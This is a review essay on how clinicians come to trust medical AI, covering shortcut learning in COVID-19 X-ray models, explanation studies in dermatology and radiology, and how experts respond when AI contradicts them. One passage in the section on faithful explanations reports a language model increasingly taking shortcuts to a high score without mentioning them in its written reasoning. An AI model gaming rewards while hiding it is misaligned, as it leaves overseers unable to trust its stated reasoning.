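Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published AI models that appeared to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt similar models and found that most of their performance came from features unrelated to disease. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that happens to predict the answer in its training data.

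The cause was how researchers had assembled the data. DeGrave and colleagues used the same method, taking positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at one US hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the image or the patient's posture, therefore also separated positive from negative images. A model could classify the training images correctly by identifying their source, without using any information from the lungs.

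The models did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models also lost performance on the Spanish images. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so harder cases alone did not explain it.

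Heatmaps from DeGrave and colleagues sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the diaphragm, the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To confirm that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

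A radiologist who judged such a model by its answers would have had little chance of noticing the shortcut. Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of images from its original sources, the radiologist is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 86 per cent of cases, and she would agree just as often with a 95 per cent accurate model that really did recognise diseased lungs. Her agreement with the shortcut model would fall only at a new hospital, where it would already be giving wrong answers about patients. Janizek warns in a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School that the system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

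All the positive images came from one place and all the negative ones from another, which would have been enough to raise suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues want researchers to report routinely how they collected their images, so that domain experts can predict such problems. But knowing the source of the data can also give false reassurance. DeGrave's team initially expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish images because the positive and negative ones came from the same region, but models trained on those images also did well on held-back Spanish images and poorly on the first dataset.

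Validation at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. Patients' posture differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that used posture would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. An expert who saw only the Spanish test result would take all the remaining accuracy as evidence of medical skill.

Later work suggests that it matters who puts a dataset together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, contained shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while three datasets that medical professionals curated contained neither. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily solve it.

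The COVID-19 models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that they were rarely if ever used in clinical care, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. AI researchers found the shortcuts by retraining the models and editing images, which a practising radiologist could not do during routine work. Domain experts mostly learn from others how a system uses its data.

### How five psychologists assessed a screening model

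The Danish study shows how experts use such knowledge when a system presents it to them. Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at the clinic. In sessions of up to an hour, each psychologist used PrISM on invented patient records, four in all, and thought aloud while a researcher asked questions. They read each record and formed their own view before seeing the model's prediction and the reasons for it.

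Kelly and colleagues describe trust as developing in three stages once the psychologists saw some use for the tool. The psychologists first made sense of the model, then assessed the risk of relying on it, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions.

The psychologists compared the model's reasoning with their own as they tried to understand it. One display listed the inputs that counted towards a condition beside those that counted against it, much as a screener weighs a case. The questionnaire scores also helped, because screeners already read patients' answers in that form. One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights, but his questionnaire totals were all low and participants found him hard to assess. The model suggested a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to his "yes" to a question about having a phobia. Several of the psychologists had missed that answer,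 but they could check it in the record. They had no firm assessment of their own, so agreement with the model could not have helped them in the same way.

The psychologists relied mainly on the violin plots to assess the risk. They mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", which the researchers had defined for them at the start, but they read the shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes for different conditions overlapped too much, the team would need to review the case. All five considered the missing free text a significant limitation.

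They could imagine letting the model send clear cases straight to an interview, provided it took suicide risk into account. They did not want it to reject patients or make diagnoses.

Agreement also contributed to the psychologists' trust. One trusted the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then added that both of them might be wrong. The study therefore cannot show how much of their trust came from understanding the model and how much came from the model matching their expectations. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. The psychologists also formed their views without seeing any accuracy figures, and some pointed out that they did not yet know how valid the model was.

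The three stages are the least certain of the findings. The interview guide covered the prediction, its uncertainty, its explanation and trust in that order, which may have produced some of the sequence. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but think the order matched the psychologists' normal work. They also defend the small sample by citing a review in which five people usually revealed about 80 per cent of a product's usability problems. The review supports their conclusions about the displays better than those about how trust develops. Thinking aloud may also make people examine reasons they would skip on a busy day. The patients were invented, so a wrong decision could not hurt anyone, and the psychologists were partly predicting how they would feel about using the model on real patients.

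### What clinicians say they want to know

*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies found in a March 2024 search, thirteen of which discussed knowledge of how AI systems work. Mertz and colleagues cite ten of these thirteen for the view that physicians do not need an engineer's understanding but do want to know about the datasets, the development process and the testing. In one of the ten, physicians and patients wanted to know more about the data than about the algorithms, so they could judge whether the outputs were relevant to the people in question. Three studies found that openness about a system's limitations was key to physicians' trust.

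Two studies found that information about a system's inner workings did increase trust and willingness to use it. Mertz and colleagues also count both studies among the ten, so people may want both kinds of information. The ten also include studies of remotely operated robots, a mental health chatbot and healthcare marketing, so the count is only a rough guide to what physicians want.

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments at one US health system, and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 45 (79 per cent) agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Only 27 (47 per cent) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

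Darla and colleagues interpret the 32-percentage-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. The two items cannot show this, because they measure different beliefs. A clinician can believe that understanding a system raises trust whether or not they think AI is reliable. The 79 per cent figure also describes what clinicians think affects their trust. Nobody measured their trust before and after they learned how a system worked, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice.

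In the interviews, clinicians asked about the data behind a system. An intensive care physician worried about applying a model to groups of patients with little data, and an emergency physician complained that recorded vital signs contain a lot of "garbage", which would affect a model's inputs even if its training had been perfect. When the researchers showed mock alerts, seven of the 11 clinicians preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. Most of what the clinicians wanted to know was about data and evidence, which fits the review by Mertz and colleagues.

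### Usefulness and understanding in radiation oncology

Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, conclude instead that trust comes from "experiential utility rather than technical comprehension". They surveyed 80 people who work in radiotherapy, including 37 radiation oncologists and 30 medical physicists. In respondents' ratings on six-point scales, trust in AI correlated 0.57 with perceived time savings, 0.54 with clarity about how to use the AI and 0.51 with understanding of how developers build it.

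These figures do not support ranking usefulness above understanding. With 80 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.70 for time savings and about 0.33 to 0.66 for understanding. Sohn and colleagues ran a Williams test, which compares correlations from the same group of people, and found no significant difference (p > 0.59), though the true correlations may still differ.

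Clarity of use could even count as part of understanding a tool, since it includes knowing what the tool is for. And if trust came from experience with a useful tool, people who used AI should have trusted it more than people who did not. The 68 users reported greater time savings than the 12 non-users, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust. With so few non-users, the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

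The radiotherapy survey also cannot show whether understanding led to trust or trust led respondents to feel they understood, because it measured everything at one time. Someone who already trusts a tool may rate both its usefulness and her own understanding generously. Among Lu and Yin's lay participants, agreement alone produced a feeling of understanding.

What the respondents use AI for may explain why many of them value it without knowing much about it. Of the 68 users, 60 used it for auto-contouring, in which software outlines organs and other structures on a scan. Clinicians can check an outline by eye and correct it, so they have less need to know how the software drew it.

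### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overrate their own understanding, particularly of how things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, their participants rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them, answered a test question and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

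In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the same illusion with an AI model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. The participants were lay people, 107 online and 40 with a moderator. Explanations showed them how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. After studying these, participants wrote down how they thought the model worked. They then tried to predict its output for new borrowers, which directly tested whether they understood it.

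The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations and at 4.75 afterwards. On average, they got only 2.66 of the eight test questions right, against 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test barely changed their ratings, but seeing their results lowered the average to 3.64, below their initial rating. The moderated group did little better on the test, with 2.85 correct answers, but their ratings had already fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write an explanation.

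One cause of the illusion is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A psychologist may know that PrISM uses a depression score and a panic score without knowing how it weighs them against each other. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people also confuse operating a device with understanding its mechanism. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A radiation oncologist who rates her understanding of AI highly may similarly be thinking of how to operate it.

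Simple explanations can strengthen the illusion of understanding by hiding what they leave out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people found explanations easiest when they understood the stated information well but the unstated information poorly. People can also come to understand a system better without feeling that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a case in which showing people a model's internal workings improved their tested understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it.

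Professional training does not remove the illusion. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that expertise gives people unwarranted confidence in their ability to explain things. More educated people judged their general knowledge accurately but overestimated their understanding of topics in their own field of study. The participants were explaining familiar subjects, not AI systems, and none of the studies of clinicians above reports a comparable result. But an expert often judges a system by whether its reasoning resembles her own. If she overestimates how well she can explain her field, she may also be too quick to conclude that the system reasons as she does.

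None of the clinician surveys tested what respondents knew, so they show how a feeling of understanding relates to trust. Researchers could measure understanding better by borrowing from Chromik and colleagues and asking experts to predict a system's output on new cases, including cases where it fails. For the COVID-19 models, they could show radiologists an X-ray with a different letter in the corner and ask whether the model's diagnosis would change.

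## What explanations of single results add to trust

During routine work, a radiologist can't edit an X-ray and rerun the model to see whether the diagnosis changes. Many systems instead give her an explanation with each result, called a local explanation because it covers one output rather than the whole system. The explanation may help her understand how the system works, or she may just check whether the stated reason agrees with her own, as she did with the diagnosis.

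Explanations of single results may raise an expert's trust by matching her expectations or by helping her understand the system, but only understanding should make her better at predicting its mistakes. A dermatologist who repeatedly sees in the explanations that a skin cancer detector responds to rulers in photographs will expect errors on other photographs with rulers. If she notices only that the explanations match her own reasoning, she can't predict the detector's errors any better than before.

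### Heat maps, feature lists and concepts

Grad-CAM, a common way to make a heat map, works on an already trained neural network. It colours each part of the image according to how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on the patterns that a late layer of the network detects there.

A feature list gives each input a number showing how much it raised or lowered the output, as in the loan explanations that Chromik and colleagues tested. LIME produces such a list by making many slightly altered copies of the case, recording the model's output for each and fitting a weighted sum to the results. The weights describe the model's behaviour near that case and may not hold for others.

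Concept-based explanations use signs that specialists already have names for, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The system detects these signs in the image and lists them as reasons for its diagnosis.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not why. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. Suppose the map marks the lower left of a mole, and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that it led to the diagnosis. The model may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark. Because she supplied the reason herself, it is bound to seem sensible to her, and Chanda and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. If she finds nothing suspicious in the area, the map doesn't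 help her work out what the model responded to.

### Trust and accuracy among 116 clinicians

Chanda and colleagues tried to close this gap with a system that shows which signs led to its diagnosis. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the biopsy results, labelled 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and ordinary moles by choosing signs from a fixed list and outlining where they appeared. The researchers trained a neural network to detect these signs, and penalised it during training when its heat maps differed from the dermatologists' outlines. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs.

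The system's balanced accuracy across melanomas and moles was 81 per cent. A similar network trained without the dermatologists' labels reached 80 per cent, so naming reasons did not make the system less accurate.

The researchers then tested the system with 116 clinicians (82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a specialist nurse). Each judged the same 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the images were the same. In the first round, they worked alone and recorded their diagnosis, reasons and confidence. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw its explanations, which named the signs, outlined them on the image and described the evidence for them as strong or weaker. In both rounds with AI, the clinicians knew how accurate the system was overall and rated their trust in each of its decisions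 from 1 to 10.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Average trust (1 to 10) | not applicable | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). Fifty-two clinicians did better with explanations, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Clinicians also agreed with the AI's diagnosis 2.4 points more often when they saw explanations. Agreement rose more than accuracy, so some of the added agreement was probably with wrong diagnoses.

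When the clinicians saw explanations, their trust rose by an average of 17.5 per cent per image and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3 per cent. Both changes were significant, but the percentages make them look larger than they were. The trust ratings in the table, calculated from averages that Chanda and colleagues give for subgroups of images, differ by less than a quarter of a point, or about 3.5 per cent. The discrepancy probably comes from averaging percentage changes. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100 per cent) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50 per cent), the average change is a 25 per cent rise, although the mean rating is the same as before.

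The explanations may not have caused even this small rise. All the clinicians saw them in the last round, when they had already used the AI once and seen the images twice. Familiarity with either could have raised trust. Showing half the clinicians the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of familiarity.

The clinicians also trusted the system no less when it was less certain. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues had adjusted the system's confidence scores to reflect its real chance of being right, and they included the wording about strength of evidence so that clinicians could judge when to disregard a prediction. A clinician who understood this wording should have trusted the less certain predictions less. The clinicians were slightly less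 confident in their own diagnoses in those cases (7.69 against 7.82), so they may have noticed the wording without applying it to the AI.

### Matching diagnoses and matching reasons

Across both rounds with AI, average trust was 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it did not. This 2.75-point difference is more than ten times the change in average trust after the researchers added explanations. Agreement may build trust, but the researchers, like Niraula and colleagues, measured agreement after the clinicians had seen the AI's answer, so trust may have led the clinicians to agree. A better test would use the diagnoses from the first round, which the clinicians made without AI.

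The test of matching reasons avoids this problem because it uses the reasons clinicians gave in the first round. Chanda and colleagues calculated overlap as twice the number of shared signs divided by the total number of signs on the two lists. If a clinician names three signs and the system names two, with one in common, the overlap is 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the system and 0.28 between two clinicians, so clinicians who looked at the same mole often gave different reasons.

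For images on which clinician and AI agreed about the diagnosis, trust was only slightly higher when their reasons overlapped more (rank correlation 0.087). The correlation was statistically significant, and it disappeared with trust ratings from the round without explanations, so it probably depended on seeing the reasons.

The correlation was 0.23 when the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a mole. Chanda and colleagues suggest that one label caused the difference. The dermatologist who had labelled every image chose "melanoma simulator", a mole that resembles melanoma, for most of the moles. The system therefore gave that reason often, and many clinicians disagreed with it. Most of the other reasons for diagnosing a mole also imply the absence of melanoma signs, which is harder to point out on an image.

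The true effect of matching reasons may be larger than 0.087. Many overlap scores were zero, and a zero could mean either that the system's reason was close to the clinician's or that it was completely different. The clinicians had also recorded their reasons weeks or months before they saw the system's, and may have interpreted the image differently by then.

### Why studies with clinicians disagree

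Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations did improve diagnosis. They tested a modified version of the earlier system with 76 dermatologists, who each judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone and again, at least two weeks later, with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (P = 0.013), a gain equivalent to less than half an image out of 16 per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

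The researchers tracked the dermatologists' eyes, some by webcam and some with a dedicated device, but did not ask about trust. With the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations gave them more to look at, but they still examined cases of disagreement more closely. Eye tracking can't show whether they spent the extra effort understanding the system's reasons or rechecking the mole.

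The 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated device were more accurate in both rounds. Their accuracy rose 2.3 points with explanations, which was not significant in such a small group. As in the 2024 study, everyone saw the explanations last, so a second look at the images may have contributed to the gain. The researchers think this unlikely because radiologists in other studies remembered few of the medical images they had seen.

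*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found no such benefit from more explanation. The 28 participants, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists, judged breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without AI, they saw the output of a system that was 81 per cent accurate, in four versions of increasing detail. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the third added the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth marked the location at both high and low confidence.

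None of the additions significantly changed trust. Accuracy was about seven points lower with both versions that showed a location than with the version that showed only a diagnosis, but still higher than without AI. The clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand than the simplest one, took longer over it and agreed with it less. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue could explain some of this decline.

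Rezaeian and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.85 between trust and agreement. For each AI suggestion, clinicians rated "How much do you agree with AI suggestion?" and "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?" one after the other. These questions are so similar that the ratings may partly measure the same attitude. The correlation therefore gives little support for the researchers' conclusion that a match with the clinician's own decision is critical to forming trust.

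The two melanoma studies may conflict less than they appear to. Based on their P values, the 2024 result is consistent with a true effect between a loss of about one point and a gain of 2.8 points, and the 2025 result with a gain of about 0.6 to five points. A true gain of two points would fit both.

Chanda and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference, if it is real. The dermatologists in 2025 only had to give a diagnosis, while those in 2024 also rated their confidence and trust. The later system showed only its most confident explanation, which gave the dermatologists less to read and was more likely to be right. The later system was also more accurate on test images, at 86.5 per cent. But a more accurate system should help people with or without explanations, so higher accuracy could explain the larger gain only if explanations changed how people used the system's answers,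 for example by persuading them to follow those answers more often.

Unlike the melanoma systems, the breast cancer system explained its results by showing the tumour's location. Like a heat map, this shows a clinician where to look, but she still has to work out why the system classified the tumour as malignant. The melanoma systems identified the sign they had found, so a dermatologist could check whether it was there.

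Such explanations may help only experts who know the signs well. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. The 2025 study found no such link, but it measured years spent as a dermatologist, and a dermatologist can practise for years without using dermoscopy much.

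### Faithful and plausible explanations

An expert can check that a sign is present in the image, but this doesn't show that the system used it, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

Suppose a system bases ten of every 100 melanoma diagnoses on ink marks that surgeons have drawn on the skin. A perfectly faithful heat map marks the ink in those ten cases, so when it marks the mole instead, a dermatologist can rule out that the system relied on ink. Now suppose the heat map always marks the mole, whatever the system used. It looks right in all 100 cases, but the chance that the system relied on ink is still 10 per cent in each. Such a map gives her no information about the diagnoses, even if it makes her trust them more.

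Comparing an explanation with experts' reasons tests whether it is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers have to change the system's input. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that the heat map had marked as important and measured how much the output changed, since it should change if those pixels drove the diagnosis. This test can confirm that a region mattered but not which feature in it did. A scrambled image is also unlike anything in the training data, which alone might change the output.

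The 2024 system's explanations were partly faithful by design. The system reached a diagnosis by counting the melanoma signs it had detected, so a list of those signs was the basis for its answer. But the list could not show why the network detected a sign. If ink marks led it to report grey patterns, a dermatologist would see only the words "grey patterns". The 2025 system had separate outputs for the signs and the diagnosis, so the signs on the screen did not by themselves determine the diagnosis.

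Training a system to give explanations that people like can make those explanations less faithful. Chanda and colleagues trained their heat maps to resemble dermatologists' outlines, so a match between the two was weak evidence of what the network used, and they also needed the scrambling test. Language models can explain their answers in writing, which creates a similar risk. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts to a high score that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

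An explanation can influence lay people even if it is implausible. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers saw the prediction of a model that was right 87 per cent of the time. Some also saw the ten words with the most weight in the model's calculations highlighted, while others saw ten words highlighted at random.

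Workers matched the model's prediction 78.7 per cent of the time with the real highlighting and 73.4 per cent with the random highlighting. Both figures were significantly higher than the figure for predictions without highlighting, which the workers' accuracy implies was about 65 per cent. Random highlighting therefore produced more than half of the increase seen with real highlighting. Lai and Tan call this share of matches "trust", but it measures reliance, and some of the matches would have happened by chance.

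The result may not apply to experts. Without help, the workers were no better than chance at identifying fake reviews, so they had little basis for noticing that the highlighted words were irrelevant. A dermatologist would probably notice if a random patch of healthy skin were marked as evidence of melanoma. She might still be misled by a random patch inside the mole, because it would often contain something that could pass for a reason for the diagnosis.

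### Explanations that the expert did not expect

An explanation can also lower trust. In *The Impact of an Explanation-Induced Expectation Violation in Explainable AI* (de Zoeten, 2024), users trusted a system less when its explanation differed from what they had expected, and they rated it as less transparent, fair and effective. De Zoeten proposes such mismatches as a major reason why some studies find that explanations improve people's opinion of a system while others find that they worsen it or have no effect.

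If users judge the reason as well as the answer, an explanation can lower their trust in an answer they already accept but has little room to raise it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports experimental results that fit this. Users were given classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, and explanations never raised their reported trust. Explanations lowered trust in the 97 per cent classifier. For the 76 per cent classifier, nonsensical explanations lowered trust significantly, but faithful ones did not. Users reported low trust in the 3 per cent classifier with any explanation or none.

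The users in that experiment noticed bad explanations, while random highlighting increased reliance among workers in Lai and Tan's study. Different measures may explain part of this difference, because people may report less trust in a system when they stop to think about it but still follow it when they have to answer quickly.

People may also ignore an explanation when the answer is what they expected. *EUCA* (2021) interviewed people about imagined uses of AI, such as pricing a house or predicting their own risk of diabetes. When a prediction matched their expectations, some participants would accept it without looking at the explanation. Others wanted the explanation as extra support, for example to justify a house price to a buyer. Someone who skips the explanation whenever the answer looks right won't notice if the system reached it for a bad reason.

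An unexpected answer gives people more reason to check it, but an explanation may not help them see that it is wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 online participants rated job applicants with the help of an AI system. For half of the applicants, the system's score was 40 per cent too low. Participants trusted these scores less because they violated their expectations, but explanations did not help them notice the errors and even moved their ratings closer to the wrong scores. The study targeted people interested in personnel selection, who were not necessarily trained in it.

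Researchers often treat a rise in trust as evidence that an explanation has worked. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses this idea using Kästner and colleagues' term, the "explainability-trust hypothesis". They point out that a good explanation may reveal a fault users would otherwise have missed, and trust should then fall. Averaging trust over all cases can hide such changes. If an explanation raises trust by one point on correct outputs and lowers it by one point on an equal number of wrong ones, average trust stays the same, although users now distinguish the two better.

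But lower trust is sometimes a mistake. A heat map may mark the wrong part of an image even when the system used the right one, and the expert will then doubt a sound diagnosis. The system may also have found a real sign of disease that her field does not yet recognise. Chanda and colleagues accept that by training their system to use dermatologists' signs, they gave up some of its potential to find patterns that people miss. An unfamiliar sign and a shortcut can look equally wrong to an expert. Researchers can tell them apart by testing whether the feature still predicts biopsy results at hospitals that photograph their patients differently.

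## What experts do when the system contradicts them

A dermatologist seeing a patient can't wait for results from other hospitals to learn whether an unfamiliar sign is real. If the system's diagnosis contradicts her own, she may reject it, look at the mole again, ask how the system reached its answer, accept part of the advice or conclude that she was wrong.

When a system contradicts an expert's expectations, that counts against the system. It also gives her a reason to find out how the system works, and what she learns may show that the system was right.

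### How a contradiction lowers trust

Hunsicker and colleagues measured the loss of trust in an experiment where participants read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and saw an AI system's score for each applicant. Half of the scores were too low, so that an applicant who deserved 60 per cent got 20. After rating each applicant, participants reported how unexpected the score was and how much they trusted the algorithm. The averages below combine participants who saw explanations with those who did not.

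| | Accurate scores | Scores 40 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Average distance between the participant's rating and the score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

The researchers estimated that expectation violation accounted for the whole 0.44-point drop in trust. Wrong scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust, which implies a drop of about 0.45 points (0.62 × 0.72). They estimated that expectation violation accounted for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points of extra distance in the ratings. Much of the rest may be arithmetic, since anyone who rates an applicant at 60 from the CV alone is 40 points from a score of 20, whether or not the score is surprising.

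Participants only partly corrected the wrong scores, moving at most 27 points away from them on average when a full correction needed 40. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the scores acted as anchors, pulling participants' estimates towards the numbers they had just seen.

The evidence that expectation violation causes the loss of trust is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers controlled the accuracy of the scores but only measured expectation violation, with a single question asked alongside the one about trust. They had also registered a different causal model before the study and adopted this one later. Only about 40 per cent of participants had any experience of selecting applicants, though accounting for this did not change the main results.

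The design also meant that participants who were surprised by a score usually had good reason to doubt it. Six graduate students in organisational psychology had set each applicant's "true" suitability by reading the CVs, and the researchers kept only applicants on whom the students largely agreed. The experiment did not include a system that was right when people were wrong. With such a system, the same surprise would lower trust in a correct output.

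### Looking at the case again

Lebovitz and colleagues observed 40 radiologists at work in one hospital over ten months. The group included the chest radiologists searching for nodules, as well as breast and children's radiologists. The AI tools in all three departments gave no reasons for their results, and they contradicted the radiologist's first judgement in most of the cases observed. The contradictions made the radiologists less certain, but only those in the chest department regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses.

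When the tool marked an unexpected spot, the chest radiologists enlarged the area, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", but it was mostly verification. The radiologists learned whether the spot was a nodule, which was what they needed to know, but little about how the tool worked.

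A contradiction can build trust if the expert checks it and finds that the system was right. One chest radiologist said that the tool occasionally "picks up things that you looked at yourself and you totally ignored", which made her always want to consult it. Cases where the tool agreed with her could not have shown her that it finds nodules she misses.

On a typical day, each of the breast radiologists assessed over 100 patients and spent less than three minutes on each one. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark from the tool and dismissed it as a false alarm. They also ignored the tool when it failed to mark an area that worried them. One explained that they could not call off a biopsy just because the tool had not marked the area.

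The children's radiologists estimated bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has a standard image for each year of age. The tool gave more precise answers, such as 11 years 8 months, but they could not see how it reached them. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Some of these disagreements may not have mattered much, because the main medical question was whether a child's bone age was normal, and in published tests the tool had matched radiologists on that question over 95 per cent of the time.

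Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists investigated the tool's results: the tool reduced their uncertainty, they had more time than the breast radiologists, and a CT scan contains far more to examine than a single X-ray. The departments differed in all these ways at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. Enthusiasm for AI probably does not explain the difference, because attitudes were similar across departments. An explanation of the tool's results might have helped the children's radiologists. The developers' method could produce heat maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

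### Asking for an explanation

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied what HIV specialists want from explanations. They showed a prototype to 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It was designed to predict whether a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus, and an extra view listed the facts that had most influenced the prediction.

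Wu and colleagues conclude that participants most often sought explanations only when a prediction differed from their own judgement. As evidence, they quote one clinician, who said they would ask why if the system rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably would not ask if the two ratings matched. The study did not count requests for explanations. The prototype was a static mock-up with preset risk levels for three example patients, so no participant disagreed with a working model.

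Other participants wanted explanations for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Two wanted to know how much of a patient's risk came from problems such as homelessness or lack of transport, because the clinic could try to fix those. Another said she would probably trust the risk figure more if she understood how the system calculated it. Disagreement may make experts more curious about how a system reached its result, but the study does not show that it is the main reason they want explanations.

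### Accepting part of the advice

A doctor can follow part of a treatment recommendation, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether a spot is a nodule. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this with 24 intensive-care clinicians, most of them senior physicians. The clinicians used real patients' records to make simulated decisions about treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They decided whether to change the patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

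The AI system sorted patients into 750 groups by measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. For each group, it used past patients' records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would best reduce deaths, and recommended that combination. The researchers did not score the clinicians' accuracy, because nobody can know at the time which treatment is best for an individual patient. They chose cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

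Each clinician treated one patient without AI and three with it, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
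| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

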